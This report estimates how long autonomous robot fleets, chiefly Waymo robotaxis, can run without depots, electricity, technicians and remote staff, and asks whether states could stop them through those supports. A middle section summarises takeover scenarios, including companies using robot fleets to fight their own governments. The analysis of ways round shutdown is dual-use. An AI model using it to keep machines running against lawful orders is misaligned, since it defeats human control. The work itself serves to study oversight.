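# How autonomous robot fleets depend on depots, charging, maintenance and remote operators, and whether states can stop them that way

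## What does an autonomous robot fleet need to keep running?

An autonomous robot fleet is a group of robots or vehicles that one operator runs through shared software, staff and sites. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver, are the kind most people have seen. Driverless trucks, delivery drones, warehouse robots and humanoids also work in fleets. According to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States and had more than 3,800 cars serving 14 cities by September 2026.

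Autonomous robots do their work on their own, but they depend on others for upkeep. A driverless car still needs somewhere to park, a charger, a mechanic, a working data link and a permit, and other people control most of those things. Operators have long treated this dependence as a matter of cost, but it is also political, because whoever controls what a fleet needs may be able to stop it.

### A robotaxi's day

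The cars start the day at a depot, a fixed site where workers charge, clean, inspect, repair and park them. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that follow. It is based on earlier literature and discussions among experts, because the large operators publish little about their methods. Practice at any one company will differ in detail.

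In the scheme described by Wolf and colleagues, a car needs a charger, an on-site worker, a data link and a remote operator's approval before it picks up its first passenger. The car starts at its charger with the automated driving system (the hardware and software that does the whole driving task) switched off. The on-site worker, called a field operator, unplugs the car, checks that it is roadworthy and powers up its sensors and controls. A remote operator in a control centre connects to the car to test the link, then activates the driving system, which computes a starting path. The car pulls out once the remote operator approves, and the operator watches for a while before disconnecting. After that, the car sends its position and status to the control centre, where a fleet manager monitors all the cars together. Wolf and colleagues think software could later take over the activation step.

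Most of the day is then ordinary driving, but sometimes the car reaches something its software cannot settle, such as a closed road. Waymo's *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix*, an account from the service's early years, explains that a car may stop at a closure and ask staff for confirmation before it plots another route. Staff can then alert the rest of the fleet. This is called remote assistance. A person elsewhere gives advice or confirmation while the vehicle's own system keeps driving. In remote driving, by contrast, a person outside the vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates it directly. German law still prohibited remote driving when Wolf and colleagues wrote. Waymo's service does not rely on it, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). Its remote staff, about 70 on duty at any time, answer requests from the cars, and the driving system can use or reject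 the advice.

If nobody can resolve the problem, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stopped and stable state, and stays there. In Wolf and colleagues' scheme, a poor network connection is enough to keep it there, because the remote operator cannot enter an alternative manoeuvre. After a crash or a technical defect, the operator shuts the driving system down and a field operator travels to the car. Jacobs's *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* describes Waymo cars that halt merely because a door has not fully latched. The company pays people to come and shut the door, and finds some of them through a towing app called Honk.

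A robotaxi returns to a depot when its battery runs low. Business Insider's *Take a look inside Waymo's largest robotaxi depot* (2026) describes a site in San Francisco's Bayview district that can service hundreds of cars. Workers from Transdev and other contractors plug in the chargers and clean the interiors, while mechanics change brakes and fluids and replace lidars, the laser sensors that measure distance. The lidar dome on each roof flashes a coloured symbol to show workers whether the car needs charging or troubleshooting. Reist's *Cleaning Up Poop* (2026) interviews a former contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots, whose duties, as Jalopnik summarises them, also included getting the cars into the right spots and collecting their data. Waymo compares its technicians' regular checks of the self-driving hardware to pre-flight checks on an aircraft.

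### The six supports

Six kinds of support appear in that day.

- Sites. Robotaxis need depots close to their customers. Waymo had nearly 1,000 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2026 and several depots to serve them.
- Electricity. Waymo's fleets are fully electric, and its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana, whom Burleigh (2026), in *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*, quotes, credits outside charging companies with "pulling those wires from the utility company". The streets need power too. When a substation fire blacked out nearly a third of the local utility's San Francisco customers in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights, some of them in the middle of the intersection, and the company paused service, as Fortune (2025) reported.
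- Technicians and parts. Cleaners belong here, and so do the people who shut doors. Some parts, such as tyres, are ordinary goods. Others, such as the sensors that Waymo designs itself, have few sources.
- Servers and networks. They assign trips to cars, carry status data and connect the cars to staff.
- Remote staff. This covers the remote operators, the fleet managers and the people who talk to riders and emergency services.
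- Legal permission. California splits it between two agencies. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Cover Sheet* (2025) asks the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for territory that the Department of Motor Vehicles had already approved.

Permission is the odd one out. A car with a flat battery cannot move, whatever its owner wants. A car without a permit can.

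What a fleet needs depends on the type of robot. Driverless trucks run long routes between a few terminals, and many burn diesel, so fuel deliveries matter more than chargers. A truck may also break down hours from the nearest mechanic. Delivery drones fly for minutes rather than hours on a battery, so they need launch sites near their customers, and they need permission from an aviation authority. Warehouse robots hardly ever leave one building, which also houses their chargers, wireless network and repair staff. They need no road permit, but closing the building stops all of them.

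Upkeep is a bigger burden for humanoids and the small robots that deliver meals along pavements than it is for robotaxis. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when machines could do without people. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars, saw Starship's delivery robots working well six years earlier, and suspects that the human labour of maintaining them is one reason they have not spread everywhere. He also contrasts the human body, which works for decades, with a humanoid prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. He offers this as an illustration, not a measurement. If it is roughly right, a humanoid fleet would need far more charging and repair per hour of work than a robotaxi fleet.

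### Why the supports are in dispute

Some researchers fear that a company's robots could be used as an armed force. Tom Davidson, who studies seizures of power at the research group Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that a group could build its own armed forces and economic strength and use them to overthrow the government, a route he calls "self-built hard power". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also raises the possibility that a non-state actor could build an automated military from scratch.

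Critch and Tsimerman (2025) give the fullest version in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, a story in which, by 2029, privately owned robots mine and manufacture enough to produce more robots without outside help. Staff grow more loyal to their companies than to their countries. One company destroys foreign spy drones over its facilities and strikes back abroad without authority. Its own government sends in law enforcement, the company responds with a covert cyberattack, and the government turns to military force. Other robotics companies then take up arms against their own governments. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid.

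GZERO Media's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* argues that states have leverage over technology companies because the servers, data centres, money and people behind them are physically located in territory that states control. The idea predates the current AI companies. According to Movius (2007), a review of Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu's book *Who Controls the Internet?*, the book's main argument is that national governments still regulate the internet through coercion and control over local intermediaries.

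Neither of those sources is about robots, so applying the reply to fleets is an inference. Robotaxis are an easier case than websites in one respect, because a San Francisco taxi has to be charged and cleaned locally, while a website can serve the city from another continent. The local intermediaries are also easy to identify: the electric utility, the charging companies and Transdev. Critch and Tsimerman's story escapes the reply only because its robots already run their own mines and factories, whereas Waymo still hires people to shut car doors. States seem to have these levers, but it is less clear whether they would work on a company that refused to obey.

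### What makes a support a choke point

A choke point is a support that an outsider can reach, that is hard to replace quickly, and whose loss stops much of a fleet. Not everything a fleet needs meets this definition, and four tests identify the supports that do.

1. How concentrated is it? If 1,000 cars can charge at only three sites, closing three sites is enough. If they can use any public charger in the city, it is not.
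2. Can the state reach it? Santa Monica has sued Waymo to stop a depot from operating past its curfew, which a city can do because the depot stands on its land. Some of Waymo's remote assistance staff work outside the United States. American police cannot walk into their office, although an American court can still give orders to the company.
3. How fast does its loss take effect? A lost data link can matter within minutes, a missing brake supplier perhaps only after months.
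4. How easily can the operator replace it? A new cleaning contractor may take days to find. A large new grid connection is a construction project.

A support can do well on three tests and still be of little use for stopping a fleet. Suppose only one factory can make a fleet's roof sensors, and it is inside the country. Closing it would wear the fleet down over months but do nothing in an emergency. Withdrawing the people who shut car doors would have the opposite problem. A car with an open door stops at once, but almost anyone nearby can close the door.

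One or two agencies control a fleet's legal permission, they can suspend it in a day, and the operator can't get it from anyone else. But suspending it stops the fleet only if the operator obeys or somebody enforces the order through the other five supports.

### Stopping a fleet, possessing it and using it

A government that moves against a fleet could want to stop it, possess it or use it. Stopping it means that the robots no longer do their task, possessing it means physically holding the machines, and using it means getting them to work for the new holder.

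Stopping a fleet, taking possession of its cars and running its taxi service are different things. Officials who cut a fleet's data link may stop it without gaining possession of any cars, because they are then scattered across the city. Police who lock a depot's gates overnight possess every car inside, but cars still on the road keep driving until they need a charge. Neither action gives anyone a working taxi service. Wolf and colleagues describe a sequence in which a car leaves its parking place only after a remote operator has connected to it, activated its driving system and authorised the start. To run the service, whoever seizes the cars also needs that operator, or the operator's access to the system, along with the servers, chargers and mechanics.

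A state may be able to stop a fleet by disabling just one of its supports, but it needs nearly all of them working to use the fleet itself. If it destroys the servers to halt the fleet, it also loses the chance to run it. To take over the fleet, it has to leave the supports intact and win over the people who operate them. States face a similar choice with the internet. *Infrastructural power* sorts state strategies towards the internet's "points of control" into six types, and lists breaking up a key node separately from hijacking one.

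If the fear is that a fleet will serve as a private force, being able to stop it would usually be enough. The ability to operate the fleet matters when someone might capture it and use it for new purposes.

### Endurance

How much time a cut-off leaves everyone is the fleet's endurance: the time from losing a support until fewer than half of the fleet's robots can still do the task in question. Each support has its own figure. For a fleet that loses several at once the rule is simple. It lasts only as long as the support that fails first. In symbols, if the fleet would last E₁ without one support, E₂ without another and so on, then

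E ≤ min(E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ).

In an invented example, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis can last 20 days without technicians, 10 hours without electricity and 5 hours without remote staff. If it loses technicians and electricity together, it lasts 10 hours. If it loses remote staff as well, it lasts 5. Neither generators nor enough spare parts to go 40 days without technicians would extend those 5 hours. The fleet would last longer only if it could manage without remote staff, and then only up to 10 hours, when its batteries would run out.

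The formula has a "less than or equal" sign because losses from different causes can add up. Suppose that after four hours, flat batteries have stopped 250 of a fleet's 1,000 cars and unanswered requests for help have stopped 350 others. Only 400 can still work, so the fleet's endurance has already ended, although neither cause alone has stopped half the cars.

How long a fleet lasts without recharging also depends on how the operator uses it, so any endurance figure should state the workload it assumes. If each of the 1,000 cars can drive for 10 hours on a full battery and all of them go out at once, the whole fleet is flat after 10 hours. If the operator sends out 100 at a time and keeps the rest parked, it takes 60 hours for more than half of the fleet to run flat, ignoring the little charge that parked cars lose.

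It also depends on the task. A car with a filthy back seat cannot take a paying passenger, but it can still drive across town. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after the Fourth of July fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge in 2026, and that several ran out of battery. These cars were a small part of the local fleet, so the fleet as a whole could keep running. The cars with flat batteries could no longer carry anyone but could still block a street, and the stalled cars snarled traffic for hours.

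## How long can a fleet run without its depots and electricity?

A robotaxi with a full battery can drive in city traffic for about 12 hours. If every charger within reach stopped working at a random moment, half of a busy fleet would probably stop within seven or eight hours. But a government would struggle to cut off every charger, because a fleet in a large city has several depots and many public chargers nearby, and its operator can bring in generators.

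### Who owns and powers the depots

A robotaxi company needs four to six sites to charge and service its cars in a mid-sized market, according to Ming Maa, whose company Moove manages Waymo's cars in Phoenix. Brett Hauser, the head of Voltera, which builds charging depots, says that one depot needs 4 to 12 megawatts and that this much power is hard to find in a city centre. Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* (2026) reports both estimates. Four megawatts would run roughly 3,000 American homes. Voltera has built 10 sites with 40 megawatts between them, an average of 4 megawatts each.

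Uber has published unusually full details of a depot it plans for Houston. Axios' *Why Uber is spending big on robotaxi depots and charging infrastructure* (2026) describes a long lease on a 50,000-square-foot site with 40 chargers and 15 maintenance bays, and InsideEVs adds that the site will have access to 4 megawatts of power. From mid-2027, the depot will serve Lucid cars that run on Nuro's software.

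Other sites have similar numbers of chargers. Since August 2024, the company Terawatt has run 29 fast chargers for ride-hail fleets at a gated hub near Los Angeles airport, which the California Energy Commission (2026) helped fund. Voltera bought a three-storey garage in San Francisco to house 40 chargers, according to Electrify News' *Voltera Charging Garage Coming to San Francisco*, and Clean Trucking's *Voltera opening light-duty charging facilities in four states* reports plans for 79 in Miami. Depots have grown since 2022, when Waymo's San Francisco depot had 19 fast chargers and a little over 2 megawatts of power.

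The company whose cars use a depot often owns neither the land nor the chargers. Waymo, for example, uses two lots on Broadway in Santa Monica, where neighbours have reported as many as 58 cars at a single site. SMF Property Holdings owns the land and Voltera runs the chargers (Hall 2026, *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*). Southern California Edison delivers the electricity. According to Waymo's complaint, summarised in SMDP's *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*, the city issued permits in October 2023 that explicitly allow charging around the clock. Voltera told S&P Global that it owns most of its sites and leases only a few, so elsewhere it is often the landlord too.

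A government that wanted to close a depot like these could therefore go to the landlord, the charging company or the utility without dealing with the robotaxi company. Uber is reducing its exposure to such outsiders. It has brought depots and logistics in-house, while Waymo hired Element Fleet Management to run its San Diego operations, according to AV Fleet Tech's *Uber just quantified what an AV depot actually costs* (2026). But Uber still leases the Houston building and depends on the local grid.

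### How long a battery lasts

One division gives the endurance of a single robot:

hours of work = usable battery energy (kWh) ÷ average power draw (kW).

Most of Waymo's cars are Jaguar I-PACEs. AV Fleet Tech counts 3,871 of them in a June 2026 software recall. The car's battery stores 90 kilowatt-hours, of which about 85 are usable, and the US government's range rating for most model years is 234 miles. Moving the car therefore takes about 0.36 kilowatt-hours a mile, or 5.4 kilowatts at an average of 15 miles per hour. Sensors, computers and air conditioning might take another 1.5 kilowatts. Both the speed and the 1.5 kilowatts are assumptions. With them,

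85 kWh ÷ 6.9 kW ≈ 12 hours,

in which the car covers about 185 miles. At 10 miles per hour it would last nearly 17 hours, and at 20 a little under 10. The distance changes much less, from about 165 miles to 195.

That range is very close to what the average car drives in a day. In February 2026, Waymo reported that its fleet of 3,000 vehicles drove more than four million miles a week, or about 190 miles per vehicle per day. So the average car uses roughly one full battery a day. This average includes cars that spend the day in a workshop, so a car in service probably has to charge more than once. Chargers and batteries lose perhaps a tenth of the energy as heat, so the average car needs about 100 kilowatt-hours a day from the grid.

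Published figures for drones and humanoids usually include battery size and running time, so the same formula can be used to calculate their power. According to its Chinese manufacturer, DJI, the FlyCart 30 delivery drone has two batteries that together hold 4 kilowatt-hours, enough to carry 30 kilograms for about 18 minutes. It therefore draws about 13 kilowatts, nearly twice as much as a robotaxi in city traffic. Drones for small parcels are much lighter and need less power, but they also carry smaller batteries. The American company Figure says its Figure 03 humanoid has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery and runs for about five hours. That is much longer than the hour or two in Lee's example, though it is the company's own figure.

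| Robot | Usable energy | Average draw | Work per charge | Grid energy per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi (Jaguar I-PACE) | 85 kWh | 6.9 kW | 12 hours | about 100 kWh |
| Delivery drone (FlyCart 30, full load) | 4 kWh | 13 kW | 18 minutes | about 90 kWh for 20 flights |
| Humanoid (Figure 03) | 2.3 kWh | 0.46 kW | 5 hours | about 10 kWh |

The last column assumes that the humanoid works around the clock except while it charges at 2 kilowatts, the rate Figure gives. A humanoid fleet would stop sooner than a robotaxi fleet after a power cut. But ten humanoids need only as much energy as one car, and an ordinary wall socket can charge them, though slowly.

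A fleet never starts with every battery full. Suppose that when the power goes off, the cars' charge ranges evenly from 20 to 100 percent. The middle car then has 60 percent left, or about seven hours of driving. If all the cars keep driving, the fleet's endurance ends after those seven hours, when half the cars have stopped. The operator would have closer to 12 hours if the power went off early in the morning, after a night of charging, and less than seven if it went off late on a busy evening.

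A stationary car uses less energy than a moving one, but it still drains its battery if the computers stay on. At 1.5 kilowatts, a full battery would last about 57 hours. The cars that went flat in a single evening during the Fourth of July jam in San Francisco must have had little charge left when they got stuck, probably after a long day of holiday trips. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that had not moved for as long as 20 minutes, in a jam that took several hours to clear. Four hours at 1.5 kilowatts would use only 6 kilowatt-hours, or 7 percent of a battery, and double the draw would use only 14 percent. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) puts the number of affected cars at around a dozen, well below The Next Web's count.

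A parked car with its driving system off can wait for weeks. Sending out a tenth of the cars at a time, as in the earlier rationing example, would therefore let a fully charged Jaguar fleet run for three days instead of 12 hours. Rationing would ruin a taxi business, which would lose nine-tenths of its rides, but it would matter less to someone who needed only a few cars at any moment.

Drones can make their charge last longer in the same way, but only on the ground, because hovering saves almost no energy. At a launch site that has lost power, the number of charged spare batteries matters more than the number of drones, because each fresh pair keeps a FlyCart in the air for another 18 minutes.

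### How many cars one depot can sustain

A depot's capacity follows from its chargers:

vehicles sustained = chargers × power per charger × hours of charging per day ÷ daily energy per vehicle.

AV Fleet Tech notes that 4 megawatts across Houston's 40 chargers come to about 100 kilowatts each. Voltera's passenger-car sites have almost the same ratio. CCJ's *Voltera opening light-duty charging facilities in four states* gives them 294 charging stalls and 28 megawatts, or 95 kilowatts per stall. If the Houston cars needed as much energy as Waymo's Jaguars, the depot could sustain

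40 × 100 kW × 24 h ÷ 100 kWh = 960 cars.

No depot runs like that, because cars arrive in clumps, wait for workers to plug them in and charge more slowly as their batteries fill. The average load is 40 to 60 percent of the peak, according to AV Fleet Tech's *The Ojai is here*, which would lower the figure to about 380 to 580 cars. That is consistent with Waymo's Bayview depot, which can service hundreds of cars.

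The unused half of the capacity makes a fleet harder to stop. Suppose a city has five identical depots that normally run at half load. If officials close one, the other four have to run at 63 percent. If they close two, the remaining three can still do all the charging at 83 percent, though queues would lengthen. If they close three, the last two can support 80 percent of normal driving at full capacity. Closing four cuts that to 40 percent. In practice the fleet would do somewhat worse, because no site can keep every charger busy all day and the remaining depots might lack parking space and staff. But even if each remaining depot could reach only 80 percent of its peak, officials would still need to close four to cut driving to less than half its normal level.

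Charging is getting faster. Waymo's new car, the Ojai, has an 800-volt electrical system, compared with 400 volts in the Jaguar. *The Ojai is here* calculates that a depot with 36 chargers would draw up to 3.6 megawatts with Jaguars and 12.6 megawatts with Ojais. Faster charging shortens each visit, so the same number of chargers can serve more cars if the grid connection is large enough, although each car still needs as much energy per mile. It also makes short stops at other companies' chargers more practical.

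A fleet of 3,800 cars, each using 100 kilowatt-hours a day, draws 16 megawatts on average, about as much as a few of Hauser's depots at full power. That is trivial on a national scale, so a general electricity shortage would not stop the fleet. A government would have to act on particular sites to stop it.

### Charging somewhere else

Waymo already uses chargers that it doesn't control. The company began service in San Diego in September 2026, and Hsu (2026), in *Waymo fleet crowds San Diego chargers, straining EV access*, reports that electric-car owners complained about large numbers of robotaxis filling public fast-charging stations and making other drivers queue. Local politicians called for tighter oversight. Relying on public chargers is inconvenient for the operator, but the San Diego case shows that they can keep robotaxis running in a new city.

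A single public station can replace a good part of a depot. Electrek's *Electrify America unveils a big DC fast charging hub in Santa Monica* (2025) describes one with 20 chargers, open day and night, in the same city as Waymo's disputed lots. Each charger can deliver up to 350 kilowatts. Waymo's Jaguars take only about 100, so the station could sustain around 240 of its cars at half load if no other drivers used it. In practice, the robotaxis would have to share the chargers with other drivers.

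Closing public chargers to one company is difficult. The charging network can block the operator's account, but a worker can still pay with an ordinary bank card, so the network would need cameras or guards to turn the cars away. Shutting down a whole station would also strand drivers who have nothing to do with the dispute. Even without public stations, a home charger can fill a Jaguar overnight. But people still have to plug the cars in, at public stations as well as at depots, so a fleet that had lost its workers could not use these chargers either.

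Waymo lost night-time use of two depots for 18 days in 2026. Santa Monica had demanded in November 2025 that the two Broadway lots close between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. because of noise, lights and traffic. Waymo disputed the demand in court and kept the lots open at night until a judge ordered the closure on 27 July 2026. The appeal court suspended that order on 14 August, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026), and Hall reports that in September the court extended the suspension until it decides the appeal. While the order was in force, the lots lost 7 hours a day, or 29 percent of their charging time.

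*Waymo Seeks Stay of Injunction Pending Appeal of Overnight Operations Ban* (2026) reports that Waymo's lawyers called the lots "a vital charging hub" and claimed that the closure had already harmed thousands of riders across the region. The judge had pointed out that Waymo could still offer night rides with cars charged during the day, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). He was not persuaded by Waymo's evidence of harm, which came mainly from a marketing employee and appeared to him to be hearsay, as *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026) recounts. The arithmetic supports him on whether the fleet could keep running, since a depot that normally averages 40 to 60 percent of its peak can do the same charging in 71 percent of the day. Waymo would still lose money, because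 daytime charging takes cars off the road when more people want rides.

A fleet can also use depots outside the city, if they are within battery range. In theory, a remote site full of fast chargers, away from houses, would be ideal for these cars (InsideEVs, 2025), but they would have to drive empty in each direction. Waymo already has a depot in Sunnyvale, well south of San Francisco. Herger (2026), who filmed it for *Waymo Depot in Sunnyvale*, found that it had plenty of space. If a car with a range of 185 miles has to charge 40 miles away, the round trip uses 80 miles of each charge and leaves 105 for work. If the depot is about 90 miles away, the round trip uses the whole charge. To keep a fleet from charging without touching the cars, officials would therefore have to deny it chargers across a very wide area or cut off the roads.

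A fleet can move its cars to existing chargers within hours, but its operator needs a year or more to build a new depot. Uber announced its Houston site in June 2026, plans to break ground early in 2027 and expects to carry passengers from the middle of that year. In Santa Monica, 13 months passed between the permits and the first Waymo charging there. Uber's head of infrastructure told Axios that a company has to live with a badly chosen site for 10 to 20 years.

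### Making electricity on site

An operator that keeps its depot but loses grid power can try to generate its own, most practically with diesel. For example, a depot that charges 480 cars a day needs 48 megawatt-hours, an average of 2 megawatts, and rental companies supply generators of that size in shipping containers. A large diesel generator produces somewhat under 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the depot would burn about 13,000 litres a day, and a full road tanker would last two and a half days. The operator would need a generator that fits the depot's electrical system, people to connect it and, in normal times, an emissions permit. It would also depend on fuel deliveries, which police can stop at the gate more easily than they can cut off grid power.

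Stationary batteries could keep the same depot running for hours. One Tesla Megapack, a battery the size of a shipping container, stores about 3.9 megawatt-hours, enough to run the depot for two hours or charge about 39 empty cars. Running the depot for a full day would take a dozen or more, which would then need recharging. Retired car batteries could also power the depot. Waymo has started to send its used packs to clean-energy projects, as Shahan (2026) reports in *Waymo Sending Used EV Batteries to Community Clean Energy*. A thousand old Jaguar packs with 70 percent of their capacity left would hold 60 megawatt-hours, a little over one day's supply.

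Solar panels could run indefinitely, but a city depot is too small to hold enough of them. Panels covering all 50,000 square feet of the Houston site would produce about 4.5 megawatt-hours on an average day, enough to charge about 45 cars. That is a tenth of what the depot could otherwise sustain, and the number would be lower in winter. To run on solar power alone, a fleet would need about ten times as much land per car, which it could find outside the city but not near its customers.

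Swapping batteries helps some robots more than others. Drone crews do it routinely, and a humanoid's pack is light enough for one person to carry. The Jaguar's pack weighs about 600 kilograms and is part of the car's floor. Nio, a Chinese carmaker, runs stations that swap a car's battery in about five minutes, but its cars were designed for them. Swapping still depends on chargers, because spare packs have to be charged beforehand and recharged when they run out.

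Generators could keep the small machines running for a long time. The tanker of fuel that lasts a robotaxi depot two and a half days would supply 480 humanoids for almost four weeks, because each needs a tenth as much energy as a robotaxi. How long a robot runs on one charge is therefore a poor guide to how long its fleet could run without the grid.

### Cutting off one site

A depot that draws several megawatts normally has its own transformer, supplied by a feeder, a medium-voltage line that runs from a substation and usually serves the neighbours too. A utility crew can cut power to the depot alone by opening a switch or pulling the fuses at the transformer, which takes minutes once the crew is there. Utilities can disconnect many homes remotely through smart meters, but the switches in those meters are built for small customers, so somebody generally has to visit a depot to disconnect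 it.

If the crew can't get in, the utility's control room can open the feeder's breaker at the substation. This takes seconds, but it also cuts off everyone else on the line, often a thousand or more homes and businesses, and perhaps traffic lights. Some of the largest depots may have a feeder to themselves, so opening the breaker would cut off no one else. Cutting power one step further up the network affects far more people, and no government would do that to stop a few hundred taxis if it had another way. The December 2025 substation fire in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without power at its peak, according to The Verge's *Waymo san francisco power outage*.

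Whether a power cut affects only the targeted fleet also depends on who uses the depot's equipment. A site that serves only Waymo can be disconnected without affecting other fleets. Uber intends to build depots for several robotaxi partners, and disconnecting one would stop all of them from charging there, including any that had obeyed every order. Hospitals, pumps and mobile-phone masts on the same feeder may have backup power, but it would not last long.

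Cutting a depot's power doesn't stop the cars inside from driving away with whatever charge they have. Locking the gates would keep them there without cutting off the neighbours' electricity, but it requires police on the spot. Cars already out have up to 12 hours of driving left, and their operator can use that time to look for another charger.

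## What do human technicians do, and how fast does a fleet fail without them?

Robotaxis cannot yet plug themselves in, so if every depot worker left at once, half of a busy fleet would stop within seven or eight hours, as if the chargers had lost power. If only the mechanics left, the fleet would probably last for weeks. But the workers who plug in the cars are much easier to replace than the mechanics.

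### From daily jobs to rare ones

The San Francisco depot contractor described the daily work in detail in an interview with Reist, and Guillaud (2026) retells the account in French in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*. Tyre work and repairs are less frequent, and their timing depends mainly on mileage.

- Every day, workers plug in each car, clean its sensors and cabin, copy its data to external storage, check that software updates have loaded and put it back into automatic mode.
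- When a car reports a fault, the contractor's usual remedy is to switch it off and start it again 30 minutes later. Sometimes it only needs someone to move it forward a few centimetres.
- About once a month, a car is due for a tyre rotation. Carmakers commonly recommend one every 5,000 to 7,500 miles, and the average Waymo car covers nearly 6,000 miles a month. Fortune (2026) quotes Mawakana as saying that people still do this job.
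- Perhaps twice a year, the car needs new tyres. Brake pads last longer, because an electric car slows down mostly with its motor.
- After a knock or a change of sensor, technicians calibrate the car. They measure exactly where each camera and lidar points, so that the software can combine what they detect.
- After a crash or a breakdown on the road, somebody has to fetch the car and repair it.

Recovering a car can take a specialist. In its job advertisement *Vehicle Recovery*, Waymo asks for experience with manual override tools and with transport that protects the sensors' calibration. Gig workers handle simpler cases, though they can spend up to an hour looking for the car, according to Fortune (2026). InsideEVs, citing the Washington Post, reports that one towing company owner in Inglewood, California, does up to three such jobs a week and says he freed a car by removing a seat belt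 caught in its door.

Depots also need people to clear traffic jams. The contractor in Guillaud's article says that arriving and departing cars often block each other, because they don't communicate and each waits for the other to move. Managers discourage staff from stepping in, so that the software can learn, but staff do so when a jam gets bad enough, for example when 50 cars are stuck. To move a car, a worker has to get in, disengage the driving system and enter a reason. Without staff, some cars might get stuck at the depot while they still had plenty of charge.

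About 70 people work at each Waymo depot, according to Jalopnik, but far fewer could keep the cars charged and driving, although the cabins would soon be filthy. If plugging in and unplugging a car takes four minutes, a depot that charges 480 cars a day needs 32 hours of this work, or four eight-hour shifts.

Other robots need similar help at different intervals. Drone crews swap batteries after almost every flight and replace propellers after a set amount of use. *CostNav* (2025) describes a delivery-robot company whose staff clean, service and test the robots every morning and drive some of them to distant areas. Warehouse robots run on smooth indoor floors, but their wheels, batteries and sensors still wear out.

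Companies rarely publish how often their robots break down. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports "minimal" hardware failures, most often in the forearm, over more than 1,250 hours of work, or only about 52 days of nonstop operation. It doesn't give the number of failures, so readers can't calculate the average time between them. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a dissertation by a researcher who has used Figure 02 and several other legged robots, calls hardware reliability a persistent bottleneck.

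*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 30 faults on 22 of a fleet's 96 robots during one run. Most did not need a mechanic, since 19 began with a computer or the network and two involved robots that were not ready, for instance because they were switched off. The computer and network faults typically lasted about 15 minutes. The other nine were hardware faults in the chassis, joints, batteries or sensors.

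### How fast a fleet decays

Suppose that each robot breaks down at random, after a mean interval M, and that nobody repairs it. The share of the fleet still working after time t is then

share working = exp(−t/M).

With an assumed M of 30 days, 79 percent of the robots still work after a week, and half after about 21 days. The time until half have failed is 0.69 × M for a fleet of any size.

| Mean interval M | Working after 7 days | Working after 30 days | Endurance |
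|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 50% | 5% | 7 days |
| 30 days | 79% | 37% | 21 days |
| 90 days | 93% | 72% | 62 days |

These figures apply only to a fleet that still has people to plug in and clean its robots. "Breakdown" here means a fault that only a technician can fix.

A fleet that keeps some of its mechanics may never fall below half. With 1,000 robots and an M of 30 days, about 33 robots break down each day at first. As the working fleet shrinks, fewer robots break down each day, until the remaining mechanics can keep up. If they can repair c robots a day, the number of working robots settles at c × M. With 20 repairs a day, 600 robots keep working indefinitely. With 10, the fleet falls towards 300 and drops below half after 38 days, compared with 21 days without repairs. To push this fleet below half, a government would have to cut repairs below 17 a day, about half of what the full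 fleet needs.

Using a fleet less also makes it last longer. If robots break down only while working and the operator sends out 100 at a time, the fleet loses about three a day and takes 150 days to lose half its robots.

Real fleets can do better than the formula. When spare parts run out, technicians can strip some robots to repair others, but this doesn't help a fleet that has no technicians. Robots also differ in reliability. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the nine hardware faults occurred on only six robots, whereas nine faults scattered at random over 96 robots would probably have hit eight or nine. Poor repairs may explain some of the repeat faults. But if a few robots have most of the faults, they fail early and the rest last longer than the formula predicts.

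Real fleets can also do much worse, because their failures are not always independent. Cars that drive through the same storm all get dirty sensors at about the same time, and a software error can affect a whole fleet at once. In January 2025 the American drone maker Skydio issued a notice about a rare power problem in its X10 drones. Operators had to update the controllers, drones and batteries to fix it (DroneXL, 2025), and a fleet without staff could not have done this by hand.

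The Afghan air force lost most of its contracted mechanics in 2021. The comparison with robots is rough because its aircraft had pilots and were fighting a war. SIGAR's *Report to the United States Congress* (2021), from the American watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, counts 409 contracted mechanics in April and 101 in June, excluding those who worked on Russian-made helicopters. The share of Black Hawk helicopters ready to fly fell from 77 percent in April and May to 39 percent in June. If nobody had repaired any of them, that drop would imply an M of about 44 days.

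The loss of mechanics was only one cause of the decline. The Taliban were on the offensive, and every type of aircraft was flying at least 25 percent beyond its recommended maintenance intervals. But the readiness of the AC-208, a light attack plane, fell from 93 to 63 percent, a smaller drop than the Black Hawk's. The Afghans had more than enough qualified mechanics of their own for the AC-208, but none at the two higher grades for the Black Hawk. This suggests that the contractors' departure mattered, though one month of data isn't enough to be sure.

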